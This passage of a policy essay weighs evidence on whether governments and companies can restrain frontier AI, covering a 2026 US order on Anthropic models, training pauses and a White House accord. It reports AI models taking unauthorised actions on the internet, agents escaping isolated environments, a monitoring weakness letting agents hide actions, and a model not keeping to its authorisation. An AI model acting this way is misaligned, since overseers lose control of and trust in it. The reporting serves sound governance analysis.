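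It is also hard to see why a legal power aimed at Chinese and Russian intelligence should be used to keep a model from Canadians. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

After the partial exemption of 26 June, the department withdrew the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. Anthropic had promised to cooperate with the government and report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the company also had to look for and deal with security risks itself, and that Lutnick could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises.

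Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often. For future models with important new national-security capabilities, Anthropic promised officials expanded access before release so they could test both the model and its safeguards.

### What eighteen days can show

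The order passes the test of governing in practice, because Anthropic would otherwise have kept selling Fable 5. It worked within hours and needed no inspectors or new agency. Americans also lost access, though the government had not meant to cut them off.

OpenAI limited a release at the government's request, without an order. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners that the government had approved, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal", Sobhan reports. OpenAI had good reason to agree to the request, because its main rival had just lost two products overnight.

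However, neither company resisted much. Anthropic objected to the order but has said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. A developer that rejected this principle might have gone to court itself, and the department's legal arguments were weak enough that it might have won. Just Security warns that, without broader safety regulation, the department may have only private letters to individual companies to rely on.

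Such letters also raise suspicion about the government's motives. The Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and some observers thought the government was singling the company out. If they were right, the episode shows that a president's officials can hurt a company they dislike, which is a much weaker power than the ability to hold every frontier developer to a safety limit.

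The loss of access also harmed allied countries. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that foreign businesses and governments were cut off without warning and had no remedy in their contracts. They don't think the immediate damage to security was large, because most successful break-ins still exploit basic failings. But they advise other countries to negotiate guarantees of access and to build the capacity to run models themselves. According to Sobhan, some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch" and wanted the EU to secure its own AI. Each use of this power therefore weakens it, because customers abroad have more reason to choose models that Washington can't switch off.

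Prompt compliance had a probability of perhaps 0.95 under both the optimistic and the conditional verdicts on capacity. Pessimists doubt that limits last, but few of them would have predicted open defiance in the first three weeks, so 0.7 seems fair for them. Compliance was therefore about 1.4 times as likely under the other two verdicts, which counts against pessimism. That ratio would fall to 1.06, which is effectively no evidence, if the pessimistic figure were 0.9, and rise to 1.9 if it were 0.5.

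On will, the two halves of the episode nearly cancel out. An administration that had promised to leave AI companies alone was unlikely to issue such an order, though optimists had more reason than pessimists to expect one. Suppose the probabilities were 0.3 and 0.15. Once it had issued the order, pessimists had more reason to expect it to retreat within three weeks, say 0.7 against 0.4. The results are

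optimistic: 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12
pessimistic: 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.105

for a ratio of 1.14, too small to count. Readers who think that officials stopped because Anthropic had fixed the problem could raise the 0.4 to 0.6, which favours optimism by 1.7. Those who see a surrender to business could use 0.25 and 0.8 for the retreat, which favours pessimism by 1.6.

These scores are low mainly because the order ended too soon to test whether governments give way when rivals catch up, as pessimists expect. Open-weight models trailed closed ones by three to ten months on the estimates above, and Anthropic claimed that no other model matched Mythos 5 at finding and exploiting software flaws. So nobody had to decide whether to keep a model off the market while a foreign competitor sold an equivalent.

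### A weaker pledge, then real pauses

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety rules. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). With this change, a developer known for its concern about safety adopted the pessimists' argument about rivalry as company policy.

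The break-ins by both companies' models came five months later, and both companies stopped some of their work anyway. OpenAI's agents had reached four unnamed services besides Hugging Face, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic had disclosed three incidents, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts that Britain's AI Security Institute added a fourth on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's own tests.

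Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards it for success. Models in this stage often run code and use tools, which gives them opportunities to escape.

| Who stopped | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, under the government's order | All use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 18 days; 14 for selected users of Mythos 5 |
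| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks; some parts longer |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days |
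| OpenAI, September 2026 | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date announced |

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company used the pause to isolate its training systems more strictly from the internet and to extend its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which its more capable models use tools. Staff are now expected to stop the activity if they can't confirm that a top-priority alert is a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says the work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

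OODA Loop reports that Anthropic paused some training, as well as outside hacking tests of its unreleased models. By the end of August it had resumed most reinforcement learning but was still holding back some high-risk parts until staff had reviewed them or updated the monitoring. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

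OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This time the company had teams of AI agents attack its defences before it resumed. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents escaped their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI repaired these flaws and restarted on 1 October, but did not announce the restart until 23 October.

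Outsiders could not confirm that it was safe to resume training. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness they found could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards it uses, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

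### Whether the pauses slowed anything

GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence of a delayed release. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relays an account that the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. Shelving it changed OpenAI's plans more visibly than any of the training pauses did.

Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, is a more doubtful case. On 7 August OpenAI said that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its safety rules, and that it would slow the model's development. A White House official said the company had volunteered that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company concluded on 1 September that Astra did reach the critical level, and released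 it two days later with extra protections. The release came 27 days after OpenAI announced the slowdown, but the company had not published an earlier release date, so outsiders cannot tell how much of that time was a delay.

The training pauses were too short to change the order of the race. OpenAI's two pauses of known length add up to 25 days. Even if the company had made no progress at all on those days, a competitor six months behind would have closed only

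25 / 183 ≈ 14%

of the gap. In fact OpenAI continued smaller-scale training and testing during the August pause. Its new monitoring may slow it more in the long run, since the company estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it monitors, for as long as the policy lasts.

OpenAI and Anthropic also paused at about the same time, so neither lost much ground to the other. Other developers carried on, and in August Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer and Z.ai, after a two-week delay of its own, released those of GLM-5.3. Anthropic itself pointed out this weakness when it called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" across the industry, which no company can create by pausing on its own.

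Helen Toner takes a more favourable view in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), calling OpenAI's August pause a positive sign and arguing that the length of a delay matters less than whether developers give themselves enough time to meet a reasonable standard. A two-week pause could be a success by this measure. But the companies chose the standard and judged for themselves when they had met it, and Axios notes that market pressure will affect how long such efforts last.

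The pauses are only indirect evidence about governments. They show that a frontier developer can stop its most important training within days and survive, which undermines any claim that a developer could not obey a government order to do the same. The companies also stopped after an embarrassment, and for no longer than they thought necessary. Both pauses at OpenAI and the one at Anthropic followed the same run of incidents, so they should count as one piece of evidence.

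Suppose that Anthropic's change of policy had a probability of 0.5 under the pessimistic verdict and 0.3 under the optimistic one, and that the short pauses and the shelved release then had probabilities of 0.4 and 0.45. Together these events favour pessimism by

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.45) ≈ 1.5

which is weak evidence, and almost entirely about will. If pessimists should have been surprised that competing companies stopped at all, the 0.4 might be 0.25, and the ratio drops to about 1. If brief pauses are just what they expected, 0.55 would bring it to 2. The conditional verdict lies between the other two here, too close to either for the evidence to separate them.

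### The White House accord

After the June order, the government tried informally to reach a more regular arrangement with developers. Nolan (2026) reports that it met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others in early August to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models, and then kept its rulebook private.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Trump signed it with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* says that the one-page document asks each company for four things:

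- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and stop them from getting into computer systems unintentionally;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the rest.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting without signing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord lets the companies choose their own auditors and sets no common method of testing. Unlike the Seoul commitments of 2024, none of the four promises commits a company to stop training or withhold a model at any particular level of danger.

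Officials and the signatories met again on 3 December and agreed on dates. The companies are to hire their auditors, set up their internal teams and announce a process for their controls by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to" have their board committees review compliance by the same date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). So far the accord has produced a timetable, which is not evidence either way on whether advanced AI can be governed.

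The audits could still become useful. Illinois won't require them by law until 2028, but the accord would start them a year earlier. METR and Redwood's review shows that outsiders can find weaknesses inside a leading developer. The next pause would be much easier to judge if an auditor could also check the repairs and publish a finding that a company had resumed training too early. But a company that disliked the finding could dismiss the auditor without breaking any law.

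### A halt that costs something

An order or pause becomes a real test once a competitor offers something equally good. Suppose a foreign developer has caught up with a model that the US government is holding back, and that from then on the government has a 10% chance of giving way each month if the optimists are right and a 40% chance if the pessimists are. An order that survives m more months favours optimism by

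(0.9 / 0.6)ᵐ

If the order lasts three months, that would favour optimism over pessimism by a factor of 3.4, which is moderate evidence. If it lasts six months, the factor would be 11, which is strong. If the government instead gave way in the first month, that would favour pessimism by a factor of 0.4 / 0.1, or 4. The conditional camp thinks an order loses its purpose once foreign equivalents exist, so it might put the monthly chance of the government giving way at 25%. An order that lasted six months would then favour optimism over the conditional verdict by a factor of 3.

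The order would need to be based on published criteria and apply to any developer that met them. Otherwise, a long ban on one company might reflect a political quarrel. Clear authority from Congress for the department would also help, because a court would then be less likely to end the test early.

For companies, a shelved model such as GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to this test. If a competitor took OpenAI's customers with a better model, and OpenAI still waited for outside evaluators to confirm that its own was safe, that would be good evidence that a developer can accept falling behind. If OpenAI moved on to a later model and released it on its usual schedule, it would have given up very little by shelving the first.
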